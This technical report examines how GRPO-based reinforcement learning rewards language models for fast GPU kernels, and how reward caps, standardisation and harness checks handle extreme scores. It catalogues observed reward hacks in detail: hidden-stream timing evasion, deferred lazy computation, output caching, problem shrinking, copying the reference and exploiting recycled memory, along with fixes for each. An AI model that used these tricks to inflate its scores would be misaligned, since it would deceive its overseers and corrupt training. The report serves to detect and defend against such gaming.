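# Reward shaping and normalisation against reward hacking when reinforcement learning trains models to write fast code

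## How models are trained to write faster code

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have used this method to train language models to write fast programs, with the program's measured speed as the reward. Most of this work concerns GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor and do the heavy arithmetic of machine learning, such as matrix multiplication.

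Good kernels take experts a long time to write. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) notes that FlashAttention, a kernel that modern Transformer models depend on, appeared five years after the Transformer, and that moving it to Nvidia's Hopper processors took two more years. Language models also have few examples to imitate. CUDA, the language programmers use to write kernels for Nvidia's hardware, makes up 0.073% of The Stack v1.2, a popular collection of open-source code. Reinforcement learning helps with this shortage because a computer can check and time a new program without comparing it to an expert's solution.

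The reward is based on the speedup, which is the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the generated one. A speedup of 2 means the generated program runs twice as fast, and 0.5 means it runs half as fast. The same ratio applies to CPU programs, which researchers have also trained models to speed up, and the arithmetic below is the same for any processor. In *Kevin*, a paper about a model trained to write CUDA kernels, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work on optimising code as largely limited to supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and imitation learning, and they present reinforcement learning for speed as new.

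### KernelBench

Most of the kernel work draws its tasks from KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues released in February 2025. It has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a neural network library, and divides them into three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a skilled programmer can often fuse into one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Level 3 has 50 complete networks, including AlexNet.

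Each task supplies a reference program and the exact shapes of its inputs. The language model must return a replacement that computes the same thing, and it may choose which operations to rewrite and how. The harness, the program that compiles, tests and times the generated code, runs both versions on five random inputs and compares the outputs. It then measures the wall-clock time of both over repeated trials. To rank models on correctness and speed together, Ouyang and colleagues count the share of the $N$ tasks on which the generated program is correct and also exceeds a chosen speedup $p$:

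$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p)$$

With $p = 0$, this is the share of programs that are correct, and with $p = 1$, it is the share that are both correct and faster than PyTorch. At the release, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since reported that *CUDA-L1*, a later system trained on measured speed, produced correct programs for 249 of the 250 tasks and a speed gain of more than 1% on 226.

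KernelBench contains no sample solutions, since the harness can score any program automatically. This made the benchmark easy to use for training, and Baronio and colleagues trained on 180 of the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. Anything the harness fails to check also goes unchecked in training. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of the benchmark, notes that several groups have independently found weaknesses in its correctness tests.

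### One training step

The simpler of the two training procedures in *Kevin* follows the usual steps. The model receives a prompt with the reference code for one task and writes 16 programs in response. The programs differ because the model picks each word partly at random. This set of 16 is called a group, and the algorithm will compare the rewards within it.

The harness takes each program in turn. It checks the format and applies some rules against known forms of cheating, then compiles the program, runs it and compares its output with the reference on random inputs. Only a program that passes all this goes on to the timer. Baronio and colleagues then compute the score

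$$S = 0.3 \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{generated}}} \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. A correct program that only matches the reference scores 1.3, and one that runs twice as fast scores 2.3. An incorrect program scores 0 however fast it runs. A rule of this last kind is a correctness gate, and its strength depends on the tests behind it. Li and colleagues have such a gate too, but they found five random inputs insufficient and required matching outputs on 1,000.

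Once every program has a reward, the training algorithm converts the 16 rewards into 16 advantages. An advantage is the signed weight that a program receives in the update. A positive advantage makes the program more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm then updates the model's parameters, and the cycle repeats with a new group of programs from the updated model.

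The final version of Kevin gives the model four rounds per attempt, with feedback from the harness between rounds. Each round's reward is its own score plus the discounted scores of later rounds, so a slow draft gets some reward if it leads to a fast kernel. The only other change to the step is that the comparison now runs over all 64 programs for the task.

### From rewards to advantages

Both *Kevin* and *CUDA-L1* compute advantages with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Earlier practice relied on an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average of the group as the expectation. For a group of $G$ programs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of program $i$ is

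$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a group has four correct programs with modest speedups, and the reward is the speedup alone. The mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.112.

| Program | Speedup | Speedup minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.15 | −1.34 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| C | 1.1 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
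| D | 1.2 | +0.15 | +1.34 |

(Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation, which shrinks these advantages to about ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

Every token in a program, roughly every word or symbol, receives that program's advantage. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of his course on training language models that the update finds the change in weights that makes each token more likely, then scales that change by how good the result was. The update therefore pushes the model equally hard towards program D and away from program A, while B and C each have about a third as much effect.

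The table shows that a program's advantage depends on the rest of its group. Program B is correct and as fast as PyTorch, yet the update makes it less likely because the other programs did better on average. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the advantages, and neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The bonus of 0.3 in Kevin's score therefore has no effect when the whole group is correct, but it matters when some programs fail. If A had failed the tests, the four scores would be 0, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, and the advantages would be −1.72, +0.41, +0.57 and +0.74. Most of the signal would then reflect correctness, and little of it would distinguish a 20% gain from none. If all the rewards are equal, the group contributes nothing to the update. The standard deviation is then zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing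 by zero.

Two other parts of the algorithm restrain the update and are easy to mistake for protection against extreme rewards. One is the KL penalty, which subtracts from the training objective an amount that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference copy, typically the model before this training. GRPO applies the penalty separately from the reward, so it doesn't change the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, while Baronio and colleagues used 0 to let the model drift freely from the reference copy.

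The other is ratio clipping, which comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). It takes the ratio of a token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that produced the sample, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

Ratio clipping limits the size of an update, not the size of a reward. For each token the algorithm maximises

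$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio and $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the band. The clip acts on $\rho$ alone. The advantage $\hat{A}$ passes through whole, and inside the band an advantage of 3 pulls three times as hard as an advantage of 1. Even as a limit on the update it is a soft one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it bounds the incentive and not the ratio itself. And as Lambert explains, if the algorithm makes only one update per batch of samples, the ratio is exactly 1 and the clip never acts. Reward clipping, which replaces every reward beyond a limit with the limit itself, is a different operation that happens to share the name.

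### Why a speed reward has no ceiling

Much reinforcement learning on code and mathematics uses a pass/fail reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, trains on mathematics with correctness as the only reward, and keeps a group of answers only if at least one is right and one is wrong, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. With a pass/fail reward, every program that passes gets the same reward, so a program that passes by cheating is wrongly rewarded, but no more than one that passes legitimately.

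Speedup has no fixed upper limit as a reward, because it is the reference program's running time divided by the generated program's. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds, a program that takes 8 has a speedup of 1.25, one that takes 1 has a speedup of 10, and one that appears to take 0.1 has a speedup of 100. The hardware sets a minimum running time for each task, but that minimum varies between tasks and the score doesn't account for it. A timing error that makes a program look faster than it is can therefore produce a far larger reward than any real improvement to the same program.

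A very large speedup can be real, however. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full one, and the reference code does this as a complete matrix multiplication. CUDA-L1 produced code that scales each row instead, which cuts the work from the order of $N^2M$ operations to $NM$, and Li and colleagues measured a 64-fold speedup. Over all 250 tasks, they report a median speedup of 1.42, a mean of 3.12 and a maximum of 120. Anyone designing a speed reward has to expect many small gains and a few very large scores, some of which are real.

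### Reward hacking and reward shaping

Reward hacking, or cheating, means earning reward through a fault in the scoring procedure instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model might submit a program that just calls the PyTorch reference and still receive the reward for writing a new kernel. The term doesn't imply intent, since the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well.

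*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It distinguishes the true reward, which is what the designer wants, from the proxy reward used in training. For fast code, the true reward is the real speed of a program that does the whole computation, and the proxy is the harness's score. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A policy is the model viewed as a rule for choosing outputs, and a stochastic policy chooses them with some randomness. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Because this set includes many policies that training would never reach, the result does not show that a given harness will fail in practice. It does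 suggest that no scoring formula will make cheating impossible in principle.

Reward shaping here means any change made to the measured score before training uses it. The phrase has an older and narrower sense with a theorem attached. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that guide a learner through a task of many steps, and asked when such extras leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer was to assign each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and to pay, for a move from $s$ to $s'$, the difference

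$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, illustrates the point with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. If it also gains 3 points for every step in the right direction, it scores more by riding in circles forever than by reaching the goal. With potentials, it loses whatever it gained by the time it completes a circle, so circling earns nothing extra. Something similar happened when Baronio and colleagues rewarded programs that merely compiled or ran. The model began to produce kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

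Caps and logarithms can change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the task, only potential-based additions and positive linear rescaling are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Suppose one policy always writes programs with a speedup of 2, and another writes programs with speedups of 1 and 3.5 equally often. The second has the higher average raw score, 2.25 against 2. A cap of 2.5 lowers its average to 1.75, and under a natural logarithm it averages 0.63 against 0.69 for the first, so either change reverses the preference. The change may be worthwhile, but it alters what the model learns to aim for, even when every measurement is accurate.

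The rest of this report examines changes to the speed reward that bound the score, normalise it against other scores, and clip the normalised result.

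## Where extreme speed scores come from and how to check them

A very high speed score alone doesn't show whether the program exploits a fault in the harness, a disturbance on the machine distorted the timing, or the program really is that fast. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, an early system for generating fast kernels automatically, produced a kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup. A user of X timed it again in February 2025 and reported that it was actually three times slower. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *CUDA Agent* before listing the protections in their own kernel-writing system.

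The right response to an extreme speed score depends on its cause. More measurements reduce noise, but they don't remove an exploit. If a program exploited the harness, developers should repair the harness and give the program no reward. If the program is really faster, it should keep its reward.

### Exploits that produce very large scores

Li and colleagues found four kinds of exploit while training CUDA-L1. They say that nobody can anticipate such behaviour before training starts.

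The most common exploit ran computation where the timer did not measure it. A GPU can work through several queues of operations at once, which CUDA calls streams. KernelBench's harness placed start and end markers on the main stream and measured the time between them. The generated programs ran their computation on additional streams, so the main stream had almost nothing to do and reached the end marker before the computation had finished. The output could still be correct because the harness waited for the whole GPU to finish after recording the end time.

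Of the 250 programs, 82 (32.8%) used this loophole, which did not speed up the computation itself, and the apparent overall speedup was 18x. Li and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the overall figure. If it is a plain mean over all 250 programs, and the other 168 averaged about 3x (as the finished system did), then the 82 must have averaged about 49x and contributed almost nine tenths of the total. A rising average speedup during training is therefore weak evidence of progress until someone has read the programs behind it.

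The fix is to make the main stream wait for every other stream before the harness records the end time. Li and colleagues note that prompt instructions were not enough and that the measurement had to change.

Another exploit deferred the computation until the timer had stopped. The program returned an object that looked like a tensor (PyTorch's array of numbers) but held only the inputs and a method for multiplying them. The multiplication ran later, when the correctness test read the values, so the test received the right answer but the timer had measured little more than the creation of the object. GitHub users spotted the exploit. Li and colleagues now check, before the timing ends, that the output is an ordinary tensor rather than a custom variant, is on the right device, and has allocated memory at a valid address.

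Some programs reduced the size of the problem by lowering quantities that the task specifies, such as the batch size, so they had less to compute.

Other programs cached their results, storing each output under the memory address of its input and returning it again when a new input arrived at the same address. In a few cases the old output passed the correctness test even though the new input held different numbers, because the test allows a small difference at each position and the old output was close enough. The training prompt for CUDA-L1 forbids both caching and changes to the problem size.

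Caching is easiest on tasks whose output hardly depends on the input. Before training starts, Dai and colleagues run each candidate task on different inputs and drop it if the outputs are constant or numerically indistinguishable. This makes it harder for a program to earn reward by returning a stored answer, however the program is written.

### A 64-fold gain from a better algorithm

The diagonal-matrix task mentioned earlier shows how a real gain can be larger than many exploits. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its main diagonal. Multiplying it by another matrix $B$ only scales the rows of $B$, the first row by the first diagonal entry, the second row by the second, and so on:

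$$C_{ij} = A_i B_{ij}$$

The reference code instead builds a full square matrix from the vector $A$ and multiplies it by $B$ using ordinary matrix multiplication, so almost every product is zero. Both matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, so switching from $N^2M$ multiplications to $NM$ cuts the count from about 69 billion to about 17 million.

That is a factor of 4,096, while CUDA-L1's measured speedup was 64. The gap is plausible because GPUs are exceptionally good at matrix multiplication, and the row scaling does so little arithmetic that it spends most of its running time reading $B$ from memory and writing the result back. Counting operations this way can show whether a surprising score has an explanation, but it won't predict the speedup.

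Dai and colleagues report the same rewrite from CUDA Agent, where it ran 73.31 times as fast as torch.compile, PyTorch's optimising compiler. The two speedups aren't directly comparable because they were measured on different GPUs and against different baselines. But two separately trained systems found the same algorithm, and a reader can verify it with a line of algebra.

Another task, from Level 2, multiplies an input by a weight matrix, halves the result, sums each row and scales the sums. CUDA Agent's program first sums the weights into a single vector, then takes the dot product of each input row with that vector. This reduces the work from about 69 billion multiplications to about 67 million additions and 8 million multiplications, and the program ran 24 times as fast as the compiled reference.

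Both gains come in large part from an inefficient reference. If the KernelBench reference had scaled the rows directly, a model's speedup would have been far smaller than 64x. The size of a real speedup therefore depends as much on the task as on how well the program is written, and comparing raw speedups across tasks can be misleading.

Extreme scores can also appear occasionally before reinforcement learning for speed begins. Li and colleagues tested CUDA-L1 after its first stage, supervised fine-tuning on working code, and found a median speedup of 1.00 and a maximum of 32.7. A second stage, which trained the model on its own correct programs regardless of their speed, raised the maximum to 48.3.

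The maximum speedup also depends on the hardware. The programs that CUDA-L1 developed on an A100 had a maximum speedup of 120× there, 63.7× on an H20 and 368× on an H100. A fixed threshold for flagging suspicious scores would need a new value for each type of GPU, and probably for each task.

### Cheats with ordinary scores

Some cheats produce scores too ordinary to prompt a check. In early experiments for Kevin, Baronio and colleagues used a much smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It often submitted a copy of the PyTorch reference. In other programs it wrapped a broken CUDA kernel in an error handler that ran PyTorch instead, or defined a class that inherited the reference's method unchanged.

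A copy has a speedup of 1.0, so it scores 1.3 under Kevin's formula. That is an ordinary score for a working kernel, but the small model rarely wrote one. If the other 15 programs in a group of 16 fail and score 0, the copy receives an advantage of 3.87. Baronio and colleagues say copying probably spread because normalisation within the group disproportionately reinforces a cheat when no honest program earns a reward.

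They switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model that could solve enough tasks honestly to compete with the copies. It still cheated, but more mildly: when a task called for fusing several operations into one kernel, it fused the quick ones, such as ReLU, and left the slow convolution in PyTorch. AutoTriton trained a model to write kernels in the Triton language, and that model wrote kernels that it never called.

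A fault in KernelBench's memory handling allowed programs that computed only part of the output to pass the test. The harness ran the reference just before the generated program, whose output could then occupy the same memory as the reference's output. Wherever the program wrote nothing, the correct numbers were already in place. This was harder to notice because a program that computed half of the output might look about twice as fast as the reference, a speedup that a good program could achieve legitimately. Baronio and colleagues fixed the fault by running the generated program before the reference.

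Limiting large rewards does not remove any of these cheats; only checking what the program does can. A cap at a speedup of 3 leaves a copy's score at 1.0 and a half-finished kernel's at 2.0. A cap low enough to reduce those scores would erase the difference in reward between good and mediocre honest work.

### Removing noise from the measurement

The speed score can be wrong even for a program that doesn't cheat. Li and colleagues saw large differences between repeated timings of the same code, and they report that this noise was particularly harmful to training stability. They use a seven-step procedure to counter it.

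1. Each measurement has a GPU to itself. Shared GPUs gave much noisier timings, even when they seemed to be lightly loaded.
2. Every round runs both the reference and the generated program, in random order. Later runs tend to benefit from a GPU that has already warmed up, and the random order spreads this benefit over both programs.
3. The rounds continue for 30 minutes per program. Depending on the kernel, this gives between tens of thousands and a million rounds.
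4. The harness divides the measured speedups into seven buckets and averages each one. If the variance between the buckets exceeds 0.005, it discards the whole evaluation.
5. The reward is the median of the seven averages.
6. The harness cuts the result to two decimal places in the direction of 1. A speedup of 1.118 becomes 1.11, and 0.992 becomes 1.00.
7. If the speedup is above 3, or above twice the previous maximum, the harness measures the program again on another GPU of the same type. It accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

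The first three steps reduce noise at its source or average it out. Running the two programs in pairs also helps with gradual changes, since a GPU that slows as it heats up will affect both programs and leave their ratio roughly the same.

Steps 4 and 5 deal with the remaining noise, using the median to limit the effect of small disturbances and a variance limit to reject evaluations with large ones. Suppose six of the seven buckets average 1.10 and a brief disturbance pushes the last one to 1.25. The variance is about 0.003, so the harness keeps the evaluation, and the median is still 1.10, whereas the mean would be 1.12. If the disturbed bucket averages 1.40 instead, the variance is about 0.011 and the harness discards the evaluation.

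As Li and colleagues describe it, the variance limit of 0.005 applies to the speedup itself, which makes it far stricter for fast programs. The limit corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is 6% of a speedup of 1.1 but only 0.1% of a speedup of 64. A kernel with a 64-fold speedup whose bucket averages varied by 1% would have a variance of about 0.4 and would fail. Limiting the standard deviation divided by the mean would treat both programs alike.

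Rounding towards 1 means the model earns nothing for improvements under 1%, which are hard to separate from noise even after averaging. Li and colleagues include the rerun because the earlier steps did not eliminate occasional large speedups caused by what they call GPU turbulence. The rerun's condition about the previous maximum matters only when that maximum is below 1.5, since otherwise any score that doubles it is already above 3.

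At 30 minutes per program, the procedure would take as much as eight GPU-hours for one task in one training step if each group had 16 programs, as in Kevin's simpler training procedure. Choosing tasks that run for longer also reduces noise and takes less GPU time. Baronio and colleagues noticed that many KernelBench inputs were so small that the fixed overhead of launching a kernel took up much of the running time, so they enlarged the inputs. Dai and colleagues kept only training tasks whose reference takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. They also give each measurement exclusive use of a GPU, from a pool of 128, and average repeated runs after a warm-up.

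### Why a rerun does not expose an exploit

The rerun in step 7 works because noise changes from one measurement to the next. A disturbance on one GPU is unlikely to recur on another with the same size and direction, so two readings that agree are probably free of it. The effect of an exploit doesn't vary in this way, because it depends on the program and the harness, which are the same on the second machine.

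Suppose a reference program and a generated program both take 10 milliseconds, but the generated program does 9.5 milliseconds of its work on a stream the timer doesn't cover. The harness measures a speedup of 20 on the first GPU and about 20 on the second, and it accepts the score because the two readings agree within 10%. Longer timing and more buckets would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. Exposing the exploit requires a different measurement, such as timing the program with a separate harness that doesn't share the fault.

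For this reason Li and colleagues had a second language model read any program whose reward jumps well above earlier ones and decide whether it exploits the scoring procedure. They keep a database of known exploits and add each new one they discover. For each program under review, the system adds the three most similar cases from the database to the checking model's prompt.

The retrieved cases should help most with variants of a known exploit, such as another way of moving work to a hidden stream. For a new kind of exploit, the three nearest cases may be irrelevant, leaving the checking model to find the fault by itself. Li and colleagues don't report how often the model misses an exploit or rejects a legitimate program, so its reliability is unknown. A copy of the reference with a speedup of 1.0 would probably never reach the checking model, because the review is triggered by a leap in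 speedup. They also standardise and clip the reward, which limits the effect of any score that gets through.

In CUDA-L1, an undetected exploit can also do damage through the training prompts. Each prompt contains two earlier programs with their scores, which the model must compare before it writes a new one. To choose them, the system sorts all successful programs into buckets by score and draws buckets at random, with probability proportional to $e^{(s-\mu)/\tau}$. Here $s$ is the bucket's average score, $\mu$ is the mean over all buckets and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Li and colleagues subtract $\mu$ to prevent large scores from dominating the selection, but this doesn't change the probabilities because it scales every bucket's weight by the same factor. At a temperature of 1, a bucket with a score of 18 would be about nine million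 times as likely to be drawn first as a bucket with a score of 2.

The second program in the prompt always comes from a different bucket, so the exploit wouldn't fill both places. But the model would regularly see the exploit as an example to learn from. Limiting the reward used in the weight update doesn't change this unless the scores in the database have the same limit.

### Failing the program or restricting what it can do

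A stricter response to a suspicious score is to fail the program outright. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that writes kernels for GPUs from Nvidia and Moore Threads, a Chinese manufacturer. Its harness checks first that a program is correct, then that it is legitimate, and only then times it. An anomalously high speedup counts as a hard failure, like a forbidden operation. The lowest reward in the scheme is −1, while a fully correct and legitimate program earns at least 1.

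The failure rule ranks an exploit with an apparent speedup of 50 alongside code that doesn't compile and below legitimate programs, so the update makes the exploit less likely. A cap can't do this, because the exploit would still tie with the best program in its group.

The same applies to a real speedup above the threshold. Suppose a group for the diagonal-matrix task has four correct programs with speedups of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 64. If the harness fails the last one and rewards the others with their speedups, the four rewards are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −1. The advantages are +0.47, +0.58, +0.69 and −1.73, so training would reinforce the three slow programs and push the model away from the only one with the right algorithm. If the threshold is above 64, the fast program instead earns the highest reward the scheme allows, because Cheng and colleagues also cap the bonus for speed. No single threshold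 can be right for every task, because real speedups range from a few per cent to a factor of 100.

Their rule against copies is more precise. PyTorch computes through a library of basic operations called aten, and the harness records which of these a program uses while it runs. Operations that only create, copy or reshape tensors are acceptable. Any that compute something, such as a matrix multiplication, make the program illegitimate even if its output is correct. Kevin's rules check the program's text instead and give no reward to code that contains certain PyTorch modules or the words "try", "except" or "pass". A text rule is simple to write, but it also rejects harmless uses of those words, and it is easier to get around than a record of what ran because a model can phrase the same call differently.

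Cheng and colleagues describe this penalty inconsistently. Their reward formula assigns −1 to a forbidden PyTorch call, but their text elsewhere gives it a reward of zero. Anyone adopting the penalty should settle which value to use, because the same formula scores programs that pass only some of the correctness tests between −0.5 and 0. A reward of zero would therefore rank a copy of the reference above every partly working kernel, and training would favour the copy on hard tasks, much as it did with Kevin's small model.

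CUDA Agent needs different protections because its model has more freedom. The model works in a file system with a command line, for up to 150 turns per task in training, and could in principle edit the script that measures its speed. Dai and colleagues use file permissions to prevent changes to the testing and timing scripts. While a program runs, the environment blocks calls to PyTorch's standard neural network functions. The model has no web search, so it can't look up solutions. The timing script also waits for the GPU to finish its work, which should include work on hidden streams in the measured time as long as the wait comes before the final time reading.

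File permissions stop a model from rewriting the harness, but they don't repair faults already in it. The hidden streams, the deferred multiplication and the recycled memory all worked without any change to the scripts. The correctness test in CUDA Agent uses five random inputs, the number that Li and colleagues found insufficient. Dai and colleagues compare versions of their system without the agent loop, the reward scheme and two of the training stages, but they don't test it without the protections, so it isn't clear how much cheating each protection prevents.

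The table applies these rules to the 64-fold gain, to a program that hides its work on another stream and reports a similar speedup, and to a plain copy of the reference.

| Rule | Real 64-fold gain | Hidden-stream exploit | Copy of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on a second GPU (Li and colleagues) | Passes if the second reading is between 57.6 and 70.4 | Passes, because the error repeats | No rerun |
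| Checking model (Li and colleagues) | Goes to review | Goes to review | Probably no review |
| Anomaly counts as failure (Cheng and colleagues) | Fails above the threshold, earns a capped bonus below it | Fails above the threshold, earns a capped bonus below it | Stays below the threshold |
| Ban on PyTorch computation (Cheng and colleagues) | Passes if its own kernel does the scaling | Passes if its own kernels do the work | Fails |
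| Protected scripts (Dai and colleagues) | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Only the checking model can in principle separate the real gain from the exploit, because no other rule here examines why a program is fast. The rerun passes both, and the anomaly rule gives both the same result. CUDA Agent's reward has four fixed levels, and the real gain earns the top level of 3, as does any correct kernel that runs more than 5% faster than both PyTorch and its compiler. An exploit that the environment failed to block would also earn 3. Kevin has no check on the size of the speedup, so the 64-fold program would score 64.3.

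In the diagonal-matrix task, a programmer could scale the rows with a single PyTorch multiplication and no custom kernel. This would avoid the same wasted work and would be a good answer for someone who just wants fast code. It would fail in MusaCoder, where the ban on PyTorch computation covers multiplication, and CUDA Agent's instructions also forbid it. Whether such a program is cheating depends on whether the task is to make the computation fast or to write a kernel, and the designer has to decide that before any of these checks can enforce it.

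## How one extreme reward changes a training step

GRPO computes each advantage from the rewards of the whole group, so one false score changes the advantage of every program in it. In a hypothetical example, eight programs attempt one task, and the reward is the speedup alone. Two fail the correctness test and score 0. Five pass and are timed correctly, with speedups from 0.9 to 1.3. The eighth runs its work on a stream that the timer doesn't cover. It is only as fast as the reference, but the harness measures a speedup of 18, the overall figure that Li and colleagues traced to this exploit in CUDA-L1.

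The mean reward is 2.94 and the standard deviation is 5.71. The last column shows what the advantages would have been if the harness had timed the eighth program correctly, at 1.0.

| Program | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Advantage with correct timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two failures (each) | 0 | −2.94 | −0.51 | −1.68 |
| Honest | 0.9 | −2.04 | −0.36 | +0.18 |
| Honest | 1.0 | −1.94 | −0.34 | +0.39 |
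| Honest | 1.1 | −1.84 | −0.32 | +0.59 |
| Honest | 1.2 | −1.74 | −0.30 | +0.80 |
| Honest | 1.3 | −1.64 | −0.29 | +1.01 |
| Cheat | 18 | +15.06 | +2.64 | +0.39 |

The update makes the cheat much more likely and every other program less likely, including the best honest one. About 60% of the negative weight falls on the five honest programs that work, and the rest falls on the two that fail.

The false score causes the wrong signs by raising the mean from 0.81 to 2.94, above every honest reward. *MC-GRPO* (2026) describes such sign flips as a general weakness of small groups. The false score also raises the standard deviation almost twelvefold, from 0.48 to 5.71, which shrinks the gap between the advantages of the honest programs with rewards of 1.3 and 0.9 from 0.83 to 0.07. The update still penalises the faster program less than the slower one, but it contains very little information about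 which was better.

Without division by the standard deviation, the cheat's advantage is +15.06 and the best honest program's is −1.64 (third column). The cheat's advantage is about 9 times as large in magnitude, with or without the division. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same divisor applies to the whole group, so it changes the size of the group's update but not the relative weights within it.

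The division does matter when several tasks share an update, as in Kevin, where each batch has eight. In the correctly timed version of the group, the failures have the largest advantages in size, 0.81 before the division and 1.68 after it. A cheat's advantage in another group of the same batch would be about 19 times as large as the failures' without the division, but only 1.6 times as large with it. Baronio and colleagues also limit the overall size of each update, but this shrinks everything in the batch by the same factor, so it wouldn't reduce the cheat's share of the update.

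### The largest possible advantage

Standardised rewards always add up to zero, and their squares add up to $G$, the number of programs in the group. If the largest is $a$, the other $G-1$ must add up to $-a$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then $a^2/(G-1)$. Therefore

$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \le G \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

For eight programs the limit is 2.65, and the cheat's 2.64 is just below it. (The limit is 2.47 in implementations that divide by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation.) GRPO therefore limits the cheat's own weight even without a reward cap.

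A larger false score shrinks the differences between the other programs' advantages. If the cheat scored 180 instead of 18, its own advantage would rise by only 0.01, but the gap between the best honest program and a failed one would fall from 0.23 to 0.02. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that as one reward grows without limit, the advantages of all the others approach the same value, $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −0.38 in a group of eight. At that limit, a working kernel and a program that doesn't compile have the same effect on the update.

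They also tested this on saved rewards from a model trained on mathematics problems. They took 5,000 groups of 16 answers and shifted one reward at a time by up to 16 standard deviations. With ordinary standardising, the contrast between the untouched answers fell to 3.5% of its original size. They recalculated the advantages without retraining the model, so the test measures how much signal disappears, not how much worse the model would become.

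The limit grows with the number of samples the implementation pools to compute the mean and standard deviation. It is 3.87 for 16 programs and 7.94 for the 64 that Kevin's final version compares. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a paper on agents that act over many steps, describes an implementation that pools every step of every attempt, up to 200 samples. The limit for 200 samples is about 14, and the measured advantages reached 5 to 9 in absolute value.

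When a model revises a kernel over several rounds, a false score in one round also raises the rewards of earlier rounds. Kevin adds later scores to each round's reward, with a discount factor of 0.4 per round. Suppose a model writes three legitimate kernels that match the reference and score 1.3 each, then a cheat that scores 18.3. The rewards for the first three kernels are 3.2, 4.7 and 8.6. They would have been 2.1, 2.0 and 1.8 if the last kernel had also scored 1.3. The update therefore reinforces the kernels that led to the exploit as well as the exploit.

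### When only the cheat earns a reward

A cheat can reach the largest possible advantage without an extreme reward, as with the lone copy of the PyTorch reference in Kevin's early experiments. If the copy earns $r$ and the other 15 programs earn 0, the mean is $r/16$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}\,r/16$. The copy's advantage is

$$\frac{r - r/16}{\sqrt{15}\,r/16} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$$

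The size of the reward cancels out, so the copy's advantage is 3.87 whether its reward is 1.3, as in Kevin, or 100. Capping the reward therefore changes nothing. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point for any reward that takes only two values in a group, where the advantages depend on how many programs get the higher value, not on how much higher it is.

Standardising also turns very small differences in reward into large advantages. *The Dark Room* found this with an extra reward for predictions. In groups where every attempt failed, standardising cancelled the small coefficient meant to limit that reward's effect. Timing noise could cause the same problem in kernel training. If 15 correct programs measure 1.00 and noise raises the sixteenth to 1.01, its advantage is again 3.87.

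Suppose a stronger model, such as the QwQ-32B that Baronio and colleagues switched to, adds four genuine kernels to the group. They score 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and 11 programs still fail. The copy's advantage falls from 3.87 to 1.30, while the fastest genuine kernel gets 2.06. Training now reinforces the fastest kernel most, but it still reinforces the copy as much as a genuine kernel that only matches the reference's speed.

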